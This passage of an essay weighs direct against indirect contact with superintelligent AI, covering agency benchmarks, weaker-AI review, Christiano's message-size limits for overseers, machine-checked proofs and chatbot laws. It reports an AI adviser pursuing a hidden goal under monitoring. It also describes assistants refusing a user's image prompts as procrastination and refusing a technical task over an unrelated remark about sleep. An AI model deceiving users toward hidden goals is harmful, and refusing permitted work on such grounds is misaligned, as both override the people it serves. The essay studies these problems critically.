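| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, say, a boyfriend or a financial adviser | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 models about 90%, Claude 4 models 12–24% |

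Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at accepting an unusual value without steering the user towards a conventional one. xAI's models accepted unusual values well but were worst at deferring important decisions and maintaining social boundaries, the two behaviours that most require resisting a request. Perhaps a model that readily questions its users protects them from rash choices but also challenges their harmless preferences.

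Claude's score for social boundaries fell from about 90 per cent to below 25 per cent within one generation. This suggests that developers can produce such behaviour and then lose it in the next release, a change that few users would know about.

The scores depend on judgements that people can dispute. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, one person's marks agreed only weakly with the average of the others' (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The o3 model agreed better with the human average, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat either set of marks as the truth about agency, and they warn developers against training models to maximise the scores.

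Some of the scoring would also make less sense for a superintelligence. The researchers assume that people shouldn't rely on a brief exchange with one of today's models for a consequential decision, so a model gains points by declining to decide. If a system gave better advice than any human adviser, refusing to recommend anything would be harder to defend, although someone who wanted to make her own decision might still prefer that it refuse.

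HumanAgencyBench tests one reply at a time, whereas much of the harm described earlier builds up over months. Newer tests cover longer exchanges or particular uses. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports results for ten models across 48,540 simulated conversations, and agency is one of the outcomes measured. Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much* describes a benchmark for mental health support that tests whether a model helps people explore their own thoughts or thinks for them.

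Developers would also have to change what training rewards. Most training still favours the reply people prefer when they read it. In November 2026, Denton and colleagues at Google proposed also aligning AI with people's long-term well-being, using evidence from whole conversations and from days, months and years of use.

Suppose, for example, that a student rates a full answer from an AI tutor 9 out of 10 and a hint 6. She will score 5 in a test a month later if the tutor always gives answers, and 8 if it gives hints. Training on ratings alone favours the answer. If the developer adds her test score, multiplied by a weight *w*, to the rating, the answer gets 9 + 5*w* and the hint gets 6 + 8*w*, so training favours the hint whenever *w* is greater than 1.

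Researchers can measure the test scores, but they cannot use measurement to determine the right value of *w*, which expresses how much her future ability should count against what she wants now. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the problem of paternalism. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values, since people and cultures disagree about what a good life is.

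Denton and colleagues also draw a warning from recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Designers moved from maximising clicks to maximising "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, which addicted users also do. Asking people whether they feel more capable would be a poor substitute, because an immediate boost to that feeling may not become lasting capacity, as *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* warns. Denton and colleagues offer a research agenda but have not yet trained a model this way.

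If such training succeeded, it would mainly reduce harmful influence and the loss of judgement. People could still feel outclassed by the system and absorb its traits and ideas over years of conversation. The training would not fully prevent any of these effects, because all the protection comes from the system's own behaviour.

### Review by a person or a weaker AI

A reviewer can block an answer, rewrite it or attach a warning before the user sees it. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues described earlier, warnings alone from a weaker AI more than halved how often an adviser achieved its hidden goal.

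Rewriting the system's answers would go further. Suppose a farmer asks a superintelligent system whether to sell his land, and an editor passes on its reasons in her own words. He never sees its jokes or its warm remarks about his children, so he is less likely to grow attached to it or take on its personality, though he may take on some of the editor's. But he still gets the system's reasons, along with any gaps in them that the editor doesn't notice and fill. He may also defer to the advice more readily because someone he trusts has approved it.

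Five physicists recently attempted a review of this kind. Yang–Mills theory is a mathematical framework underlying much of modern physics, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether it has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that on October 26th OpenAI announced an AI proof that it does, but withheld the 1,147-page text. The physicists were to decide what to do with the text, and wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

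The physicists later published the proof's computer code with a validation and an assessment, but withheld the long text so that they could understand and explain it themselves. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post critical of OpenAI, reports that other groups began using AI agents to write similar explanations within hours. Withholding the text could not prevent this, because other AI systems could interpret the published code.

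The post also argues that OpenAI's announcement was misleading. The official description of the prize problem accepts the weak kind of existence that the model proved only if the solver also establishes further properties. The public heard the company's description of the proof before the physicists' assessment, so reviewing a system's output doesn't protect people from exaggeration by the company that owns it.

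Reviewers have to read the messages they keep from everyone else, so the exposure moves to a small group. An organisation can choose these people carefully, have them work in pairs and let them stop. A harder problem is that reviewers may not be capable of the job. If Christiano is right that recognising a harmful message takes about as much sophistication as producing one, human reviewers couldn't reliably catch a superintelligence's subtler errors. They could still remove flattery and declarations of love, which are easy to recognise and featured in many of the delusional spirals.

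### A limit on message size

A very short message has little room for a tailored argument, however capable its author. Christiano used this idea in a proposal for supervising advanced AI. People would break a large task into small pieces, and each overseer would see only one piece, drawn from a limited set of possible messages. He worried that some message, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work, could turn an honest overseer against the task. He hoped the pieces would all be too simple to contain such a message.

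Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that none of 10⁸ (100 million) messages would corrupt a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ messages and did not know where in between the danger would begin. Strictly, his numbers describe how many messages someone with no harmful aim would have to generate before producing a harmful one, but they can also serve as a rough count of the different messages an interface could allow.

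People could test 100 million messages. Christiano estimates that someone who produced a message every 30 seconds during working hours would get through about 200,000 a year, and ten people would get through about two million. He thinks a modest effort to pick out suspicious messages would find harmful ones 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If it found them 50 times as often, the ten people could do the equivalent of testing 100 million messages in a year. Without any such gain, they would need 5 × 10²³ years to test 10³⁰ messages.

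Bandwidth, the amount of information a message can carry, is easier to compare in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ messages. Distinguishing 10⁸ messages therefore takes log₂(10⁸) ≈ 26.6 bits, and distinguishing 10³⁰ takes about 99.7.

| Unit | Bits in each | 10⁸ messages (26.6 bits) | 10³⁰ messages (99.7 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
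| Random letters | 4.70 | 5.7 letters | 21 letters |
| Random words from a list of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 words | 7.5 words |
| English words, knowing only how common each is | 11.82 | 2.2 words | 8.4 words |
| Running English, at one bit per letter | 4.5 | 5.9 words | 22 words |

Ordinary English fits more words into the same number of bits because much of it is predictable. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter. In one trial, the guesser got 79 of 102 characters right on the first try. From such experiments, Shannon estimated that each letter of a longer text adds only about one bit. At his average of 4.5 letters per word, that is about 4.5 bits per word, or 5.5 counting the space between words.

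Calculations with a language model support his estimate. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a model to calculate how predictable 925 short stories were. The average was 3.7 bits per token, the unit of text such models process. A token is roughly three or four characters, so each character carried about one bit.

A published conversion of Christiano's limits gives 10 to 38 words of typical English, almost twice the 6 to 22 in the table, probably because it used bits per letter instead of bits per word. Dividing the limits of 26.6 and 99.7 bits by 2.62 gives 10 and 38, and 2.62 is Shannon's figure for bits per letter when only word frequencies are known. His corresponding figure for a word is 11.82 bits.

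Even 6 to 22 words is too many for a message that arrives without context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that text keeps becoming more predictable as more of it is available, up to about 10,000 characters. The opening words of a message therefore carry the most information per letter. When a reader has seen only a few letters, Shannon's estimate is about 2.3 bits for the next one, which reduces the safe limit to two or three words. If the message answers a known question, the question supplies some context, and the limit rises by a few words.

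The correction matters in practice because ten words are enough to include a reason, as in "Sell now, because the river will flood within five years", while two or three words leave room for little more than a verdict.

A long message can still carry very few bits if people write the options in advance. If an interface can show the farmer only one of two essays by human experts, the system's choice between them conveys one bit, even if each essay is a thousand pages long. The limit also has to apply to the total one person receives. Four messages of 26.6 bits add up to about 106 bits, beyond the level Christiano considered unsafe. His scheme spreads the pieces among many overseers, but someone who consulted the system every day would pass that level within a week.

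A tight limit on the length of an AI's answers nearly prevents it from persuading users by argument, and gives them almost none of its personality to absorb. But the limit does nothing to stop users from deferring to the AI. A farmer who asks "Should I sell?" and gets only a "yes" has no reasons to weigh, so he can only follow the answer or ignore it. He may also feel as outclassed by a correct one-word answer as by a long one.

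Christiano's numbers are intuitions about overseers, and no experiment has established a safe limit for ordinary users. The epilepsy implants described earlier are a partial precedent. They did little more than send alerts, yet researchers described one user as having merged with the device. Even a few bits of information may blur the boundary between self and other when they concern something as intimate as a seizure.

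### Outputs that people can check

People can safely accept a very long message if they have good evidence of its correctness that doesn't come from its author. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reports that Alpöge released it without a version for human readers, so mathematicians had only the code and no prose argument that could impress them. An early draft was more than 250,000 pages long, and he did not want to publish a "massive unreadable travesty of slop".

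Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, is a small program that applies fixed logical rules. It rejects an invalid step however eloquent the accompanying explanation is. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using the kernel is less circular than asking one AI to check another's work. Claude generates its answers statistically, while the kernel follows its rules literally. Programmers have also written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

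Besides confirming that the code stated the right theorem, the checkers established three other things:

- **Nothing is missing.** All 175,187 files compiled, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports, and the main theorems relied only on three standard axioms, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.
- **The file is genuine.** Someone rebuilt the project on an isolated computer with no network connection and obtained the same 61.5 billion bytes.
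- **The checkers are sound.** Mint reports that two of the checking programs came with formal proofs that they could not accept an incorrect proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. The checking programs took in 17 million lines and returned roughly one bit, the verdict that the proof was valid. That verdict is more trustworthy than a "yes" from Claude would be, because it came from the programs rather than from Claude.

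This kind of checking keeps mathematicians from being falsely persuaded about the statement it covers, and it makes it reasonable for them to defer. They may still feel outperformed, and they gain little understanding. Soon after the proof's release, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. Researchers have begun turning the code into explanations that specialists can follow. If they ask an AI to explain it, they return to direct contact, but they already know the theorem is true and can test each step of the explanation against the code.

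The method also works for some software. Leo de Moura's *Lean* (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a file-compression program, and proved that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A user can rely on that property without trusting the AI. Aditya Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* mentions similar checks on chip designs and on software that calculates family benefits in France.

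### Where checking stops

A check covers only the statement that somebody wrote down. The zlib theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, because decompressing the file would still return the original. The theorem guarantees that users won't lose data, but other tests have to show that the files get smaller.

A checked proof can also differ from the text that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems, as a paper with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the code did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. Readers who trusted the paper because of the code were relying on a check of a different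 argument.

Most questions people bring to an adviser can't be stated as theorems. Suppose a woman asks a superintelligent system whether her father should move into a care home. She can check its claim about the fees against the home's price list, but she has to decide before she can check its forecast that he will fall again within a year. The best available evidence about that forecast is how often the system's earlier forecasts came true.

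She also has to decide how much his safety matters compared with his wish to stay in his own house. She can't get that from a price list, a track record or a proof. A program could verify that the care home is the best option if safety counts twice as much as staying at home, but she and her father have to choose that weighting. If the system helps her choose it, the system is influencing her values, and checking the calculation afterwards doesn't protect her from that influence.

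Checkable outputs therefore protect people least from value corruption, but they can still narrow the problem. If the system supplies facts and calculations that others can verify, and she discusses with her father and brother how much weight to give each consideration, the system has fewer ways to change what she cares about. It could still do so through its choice of which facts to supply.

### Narrow services

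A narrow service does one kind of task and returns the result without a general conversation. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that very capable AI could develop as a collection of such services instead of as one general agent. People could then use highly capable systems to design medicines or plan railways without any system becoming a confidant.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate how likely various answers are, without pursuing goals of its own. Its role would be narrow, but it would still answer a wide range of questions. It would not aim to win its user's approval or keep them talking, though a user could still treat its probabilities as orders.

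David Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme, at the British research agency ARIA, combines a bounded task with a checkable output. People would write a safety specification and a mathematical model of the setting, such as a power grid, and the AI would supply a solution with a proof that it meets the specification within that model. Engineers could then rely on the solution without the AI having to persuade them, if the model matched the real grid and the specification covered everything that mattered.

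Companies already sell narrow services built on capable AI, and a service can be narrow for its user even when the AI behind it works fairly autonomously. Axiom Math, a start-up, used many AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of code that a computer can check. Mehta reports that the agents found their own tasks and worked in parallel. A mathematician who consults the finished library, however, sees only definitions and theorems.

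A narrow service doesn't act as a companion, so it avoids most of the flattery and emotional attachment that conversation allows. It also has less chance to reshape users' accounts of their own lives, because people don't tell a route planner about personal events such as a divorce. A narrow system can still outperform people, as AlphaGo, which only played Go, did when it beat Lee Sedol.

A narrow service can still influence its users. A social media feed only chooses what to show next and holds no conversation, yet Sturgeon and colleagues point out that people often scroll for longer than they meant to when a feed is built to hold their attention. A narrow service is safer when the user makes a definite request and can tell whether the result meets it. For example, someone who asks for a train route to Leeds can check whether it goes there. Someone who opens a feed hasn't asked for anything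 specific, so they can't check it in the same way.

A narrow service can also give people more to do than chat does. The blogger thesephist argues that interface design is a problem of aligning AI with people, and that chat is the wrong solution. The blogger compares interfaces to mathematical notation, saying a mathematician would be powerless without it. The blogger imagines people selecting a thought or zooming in on a question as they would with objects on a screen, but doesn't describe a working design.

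An interactive map for a city planner would be a modest version of this. She drags a bus line to a new street, and a superintelligent system immediately recalculates everyone's travel time. She sets the goal and makes each change herself, and the immediate response should help her feel that the result is hers. She still depends on the system's figures, but she can check them by timing trips once the buses are running.

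## How to decide between direct and indirect contact

Whether someone should talk to a superintelligent system directly depends on what they want from it and what could go wrong. The decision can follow five steps:

1. Name the harm and the route by which contact would cause it. "It might be bad for her" gives nobody anything to act on, but "she may let it write every message to her partner" does.
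2. Judge how well the evidence supports that harm. An effect that researchers have seen in users of today's chatbots deserves more weight than an argument about future systems, unless the future harm would be impossible to undo.
3. Ask whether an indirect interface would block that route. One-word answers prevent long arguments, for example, but someone who wants to be told what to do can still obey them.
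4. Count what the person and everyone else would lose.
5. Compare the interface with milder measures, such as time limits, specific warnings, different training for the system, or support from other people.

The last step can change the answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose direct contact has a probability *p* of causing a harm of 100 points. An indirect interface would prevent 90 per cent of the harm but reduce the user's benefits by 1.5 points, while a daily time limit would prevent half of the harm and reduce the benefits by 0.2 points. The expected net benefit is then 90*p* − 1.5 points for the interface and 50*p* − 0.2 points for the time limit.

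| Probability of harm | Value of the interface | Value of the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 4.8 |

The interface is the better choice if the probability of harm exceeds 3.25 per cent. If the harm were ten times as bad, the threshold would be 0.325 per cent. Nobody knows these numbers for a superintelligence, but people who disagree about an interface can still work out whether their disagreement is about the probability of harm, its severity or the interface's drawbacks.

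The evidence for milder measures is uneven. Specific warnings have worked better than general labels, and some newer models are less likely to join in users' delusions. The case for time limits rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. Delusional spirals and small nudges both build up with use, so less use should mean less harm.

### What people lose

An interface meant to protect people's agency can make them feel less of it. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) had 12 people in Japan answer formal emails in three ways. They wrote replies alone, wrote instructions for an AI that drafted the reply, or answered multiple-choice questions that the AI generated from the incoming email before drafting the reply. Each person used each method for six emails, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt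 they had written the replies and controlled the content.

People felt least like the author, and least in control, when they answered the AI's questions. The differences from both other methods were statistically significant. Only twelve people took part, but they ranked the three methods in similar orders. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), their agreement was 0.95 for authorship and 0.89 for control. Answering questions was also faster and took less effort, and people were more satisfied with the result. However, they felt less close to their correspondents than when they wrote alone, and one participant "barely thought about the counterpart".

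Miura and colleagues then had people use the question method on their own email for five days. Three of the eight whose experiences they analysed felt less agency and control. One described going from author to editor, and another sometimes couldn't remember what she had written when her professor asked about it. The other five noticed no loss, which they put down to checking the drafts, changing the wording or caring about the content.

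This method is an imperfect model of an indirect interface, because it restricted what people told the AI but still let the AI write a full draft. But many indirect interfaces would share its main feature: somebody or something else chooses the questions and options. Participants in the first experiment felt less in control even though they could add their own options and edit every draft, so those two features may not be enough to keep users feeling in control.

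People who get an AI's advice indirectly also can't ask it why or correct a misunderstanding. A patient who receives a printed recommendation can't tell the system that it has confused her medicine with her sister's. Review can also make good advice less useful. When the adviser was honest, the AI that warned users about manipulation led them to make fewer good decisions.

For some people the conversation itself is the benefit. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* reports that China's two largest AI platforms, Doubao and Qwen, gave ten days' notice before shutting down the characters users had built. Some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives or partners, and others were angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover. Some parents of small children were relieved.

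Intermediaries gain power over the people they shield. If only five people in a country could question a superintelligence, they would decide what to ask it and which answers everyone else heard. They could also profit from what they withheld. A bank whose traders could talk to such a system would have an advantage over customers who received a one-line summary.

If the system changed the intermediaries' values, that would also affect everyone who relied on them. Using several independent groups, replacing their members regularly and letting outsiders audit the full record would reduce this risk, but it would cost more and take longer.

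### Control or a better result

People don't always want control. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether they preferred a human expert or an algorithm for making a decision. Each option either left the final say to the participant or decided automatically. Each also promised either a profit of 21 or 3 per cent on an investment, or a dating match that was 95 or 75 per cent accurate. The table shows how much of the variation in participants' preferences depended on what the algorithm offered.

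| | Better result | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment (211 people) | 25.5% | 1.4% |
| Investment of a real £1 (210 people) | 24.8% | 0.5% |
| Imagined dating service (210 people) | 10.1% | 14.8% |

Having the final say made no detectable difference when real money was at stake, but in dating it mattered more than accuracy. The results for the human expert followed the same pattern. People had little general preference for a human over a machine, though they slightly preferred a human in dating.

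Schaap and colleagues attribute the difference to the subject of the decision, but the size of the reward may also explain it. The better investment promised seven times the profit of the worse one, but the better match was only about a quarter more accurate. A dating service that was seven times as accurate might have persuaded more people to give up the final say.

The results still suggest that many people will try to get around an indirect interface if direct contact gives them much better outcomes, at least where money is involved. But the participants made only one choice, so the experiments can't show whether people would be content after handing over such decisions for ten years.

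### Protecting adults from their own choice

Adults often choose influences that will change them, such as marriage, religious conversion, university or psychotherapy, and other people usually have no right to stop them. Many regular chatbot users say AI has given them more control over their lives. An official who bans direct contact overrides people's judgement about their own lives, and may be wrong about what is good for them. The official may also benefit from keeping the public away from a source of independent advice.

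The case for intervening is that consent has less force when contact changes the person who consents. As in the nurse's case, a woman may approve of a change in her values only because her values have changed. Consenting beforehand avoids this problem, but that is when she knows least about what the conversations will be like.

This argument would also count against going to university, since graduates judge their education by standards that it helped to form. But students have many teachers who disagree with one another, friends outside the university, and relatives who never went and can say what they think of the result. A person whose main adviser is one system, more capable than anyone else she could ask, may have none of these. That is a reason to protect her other sources of influence, but not necessarily to keep her away from the system.

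Before her first conversation with a superintelligent AI, a person could write down which changes in herself she would welcome and which she would reject. She could also arrange to discuss the list with a friend after a month away from the system. She might have been mistaken when she wrote the list, so it should be a starting point for the discussion.

Direct contact can also be paternalistic. Yang collected users' public reports of how AI assistants handled their requests. One assistant refused to write another image prompt, listed the user's earlier attempts that day and called the requests procrastination. Another refused a technical task, citing the user's unrelated remark about sleeping badly. Because users chose to post these complaints, the reports don't show how often this happens. A user can read an interface's published rules, but she may not be able to see an assistant's private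 judgement about her.

European politicians are having a version of this argument. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would let adults switch off features such as simulated relationships, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that critics in the European Parliament want addictive features to stay off until users explicitly agree to them. Both approaches leave the choice to the adult, but the argument about consent favours the critics, because someone who has to switch a feature on decides before it has influenced them rather than after.

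### What the law regulates

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI but doesn't regulate the form of contact. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially distort a person's behaviour, lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if the company intended none of this. Open, accurate emotional appeals remain legal, so a superintelligence that slowly changed someone's values with true statements might not break any rule.

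China's rule on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, deals more directly with a person's relationship with a system. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that companies must not design a service to replace real social contact or control users' psychology, and must end a conversation promptly when the user asks. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. Just Security reads the rule as requiring a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, while Latham & Watkins list this duty only for users who show signs of dependence.

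American states began by requiring disclosure. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) reports that since November 2025, companion services in New York have had to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires both disclosure and safety procedures for suicide and self-harm, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026).

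Newer state laws regulate the conversation itself, mainly for children. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes a law, signed in September 2026, that requires companion chatbots by default to limit children to one hour at a time and two hours a day and to switch off lasting memory. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars chatbots from offering personal opinions, flattering the user, claiming a relationship with them or using personal information they shared more than 12 hours earlier. These limits also apply to adults whose age the company hasn't checked. The law exempts research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other topics, which gives companies a reason to build narrow services.

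The industry group Tech:NYC objects that protecting children "should not mean cutting them off from tools that help them learn", according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). Here again, restricting access means losing its benefits, and that loss would grow as the tools improve.

None of these rules depends on how capable a system is. The Chinese and American rules focus on companionship and exempt many tools for work and research, although people may first encounter a superintelligence through those tools. Someone choosing an interface for a laboratory or a ministry will get little guidance from these rules.

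### A mathematician, a lonely man and an official

If a mathematician receives a proof from a superintelligent system, the best-supported danger is that a persuasive explanation will lead her to accept a false result. A proof checker addresses this danger. Forbidding her from talking to the system as well would do little to protect her self-confidence, because reading a certificate that the system's proof is correct could hurt her confidence as much as a conversation. A ban would also deprive her of the understanding she may want most.

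She should therefore get the checked proof first and then talk to the system directly, testing its explanation against the code. It would help her to set out her own ideas before she asks it anything. Boudreaux told RAND that he does this because he expects to accept whatever a model gives him. If she does it in writing, she will also have a record of which ideas were hers.

A man moves to a city where he knows nobody and asks an AI whether he should leave his girlfriend. No program can check the answer, and relationships were among the riskiest topics in the study of Claude conversations. A tight limit on message length would make things worse, because an answer like "leave her" would give him nothing to think about. An editor that removed all warmth from the answers would protect him from flattery but also take away the company he was looking for.

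With today's chatbots, milder measures are probably enough. The chatbot could help him work out what he wants without giving a verdict or writing his messages. A daily limit could leave time for other people, and he could talk the decision over with his sister. The case for an indirect interface is stronger with a superintelligence, because it might change what he cares about in ways that neither he nor his sister could detect. A counsellor could consult the superintelligence and bring him questions to consider and facts he can check, such as the cost of renting alone.

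A person who wants company doesn't need a superintelligence. A less capable chatbot that researchers have tested in long conversations could provide it, with the same limits on use, though people would be better. If the person can't afford a counsellor to act as an intermediary, whoever decides has to weigh the risk of direct contact against leaving them with no help. People with little support may gain the most from AI, so a rule that protected only those who could pay for an intermediary would be unfair.

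Suppose an official consults a superintelligent AI before advising a minister whether to build a sea wall around a coastal town or move its residents inland. The residents haven't agreed to the AI's influence on the official, so the argument about an adult's right to choose doesn't apply. The main danger is what RAND's researchers call agenda control, in which AI determines the options people see. If the AI never mentions restoring the marshes, the minister can't choose that option. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* makes a similar point about military software, which structures a decision before any human takes part and produces recommendations that are hard to check under time pressure.

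The evidence for this danger comes more from theory and analysis than from experiments, but the decision would be expensive to reverse and affect thousands of people. Time limits and warnings wouldn't reveal a missing option. The minister should therefore use an indirect interface. The minister's team and the residents would list their own options before they saw the system's. A separate group of analysts would question the system directly, publish the full record and have no part in the decision. Engineers could check the system's flood calculations, while the minister and the residents would decide how much it matters to keep the town where it is. This would take weeks, so a ministry facing a flood tomorrow would need a shorter procedure, rehearsed in advance.

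Small changes to the cases would change the answers. If the mathematician asked which problem deserved the next ten years of her life, a proof checker could not verify the answer, and she would be in much the same position as the lonely man. If the official only wanted to know how high a wall must be to withstand a given storm, engineers could check the result, and talking with the system would be much less risky.

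### How failure would show

A choice that seemed right at the start can fail slowly. Boudreaux names three trends to watch: how often people overrule the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions the AI handles. The table adds others based on the harms and drawbacks described above.

| What to track | Comparison | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the system's known mistakes that people overrule | The first months of use | People catch fewer of them |
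| Quality of work done without the system | Similar people who never used it | Skills decline faster |
| Whether completed actions match instructions | The person's written instruction | The action happens, but it isn't the one they asked for |
| Values and priorities | A statement written before contact | Changes the person rejects after time away |
| Time spent with other people | Before contact, and people without access | Friends and family drop out |
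| What intermediaries pass on | The full record, read by outside auditors | The same kinds of answer keep going missing |

The overall rate at which people overrule a system can mislead, because it can fall either when the system makes fewer mistakes or when people catch fewer of them. Suppose officials in two departments overruled 30 of every 100 recommendations in their first year and 5 of every 100 in their third. In one department, the system's mistakes fell from 25 to 4 per 100, and officials still caught 3 of the 4. In the other, the system still made 25 mistakes per 100, and officials caught only 4, which is a serious problem because they missed the other 21. With a superintelligence, people may not know which recommendations were mistaken until they can check its forecasts against what happened, so they should record those forecasts from the start.

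Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose tracking which groups can settle a decision. They call these groups decisive coalitions and measure how they are distributed, how small they can be and who is in them. For example, in a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten possible groups of three, all human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten groups is entirely human, and three include just one person. If AI takes a third seat, the AI members can win every vote without human support.

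In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the loss of agency reaches its endpoint when a single smallest coalition decides everything. They recommend tracking the trend over time, because each step towards that point may not look alarming on its own. Counting seats would still not reveal the sea-wall problem, in which five humans vote on a list that AI has written. Auditors would also have to record where each option came from and whether any proposed option never reached the vote.

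The effects of a single persuasive conversation mostly fade within months, but repeated contact may prevent that. Researchers should therefore measure the effects monthly for at least a year, and again after each user has spent a month away from the system. For the best comparison, a government could randomly assign offices to direct contact, an indirect interface or neither, then compare their decisions, skills and sense of control. The interface would have failed if the offices using it made worse decisions and their staff felt less in control, without any gain in independence.

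Such a trial needs a record of the exact version of the system each office used. Without it, nobody could tell an effect of the interface from a change in the model, such as the drop in Claude's score for maintaining social boundaries. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of this kind. The paper lists version-tracking infrastructure among the emerging solutions to the problems those people face.

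Discovering a failure helps only if people can still change course. Boudreaux warns that by then they may lack the skills to take back decisions, and that removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. A ministry could test this by working without the system for one week every three months. Before contact begins, it should also decide which results would make it end contact. It should give the power to do so to someone who doesn't use the system, because heavy users may no longer want to stop.
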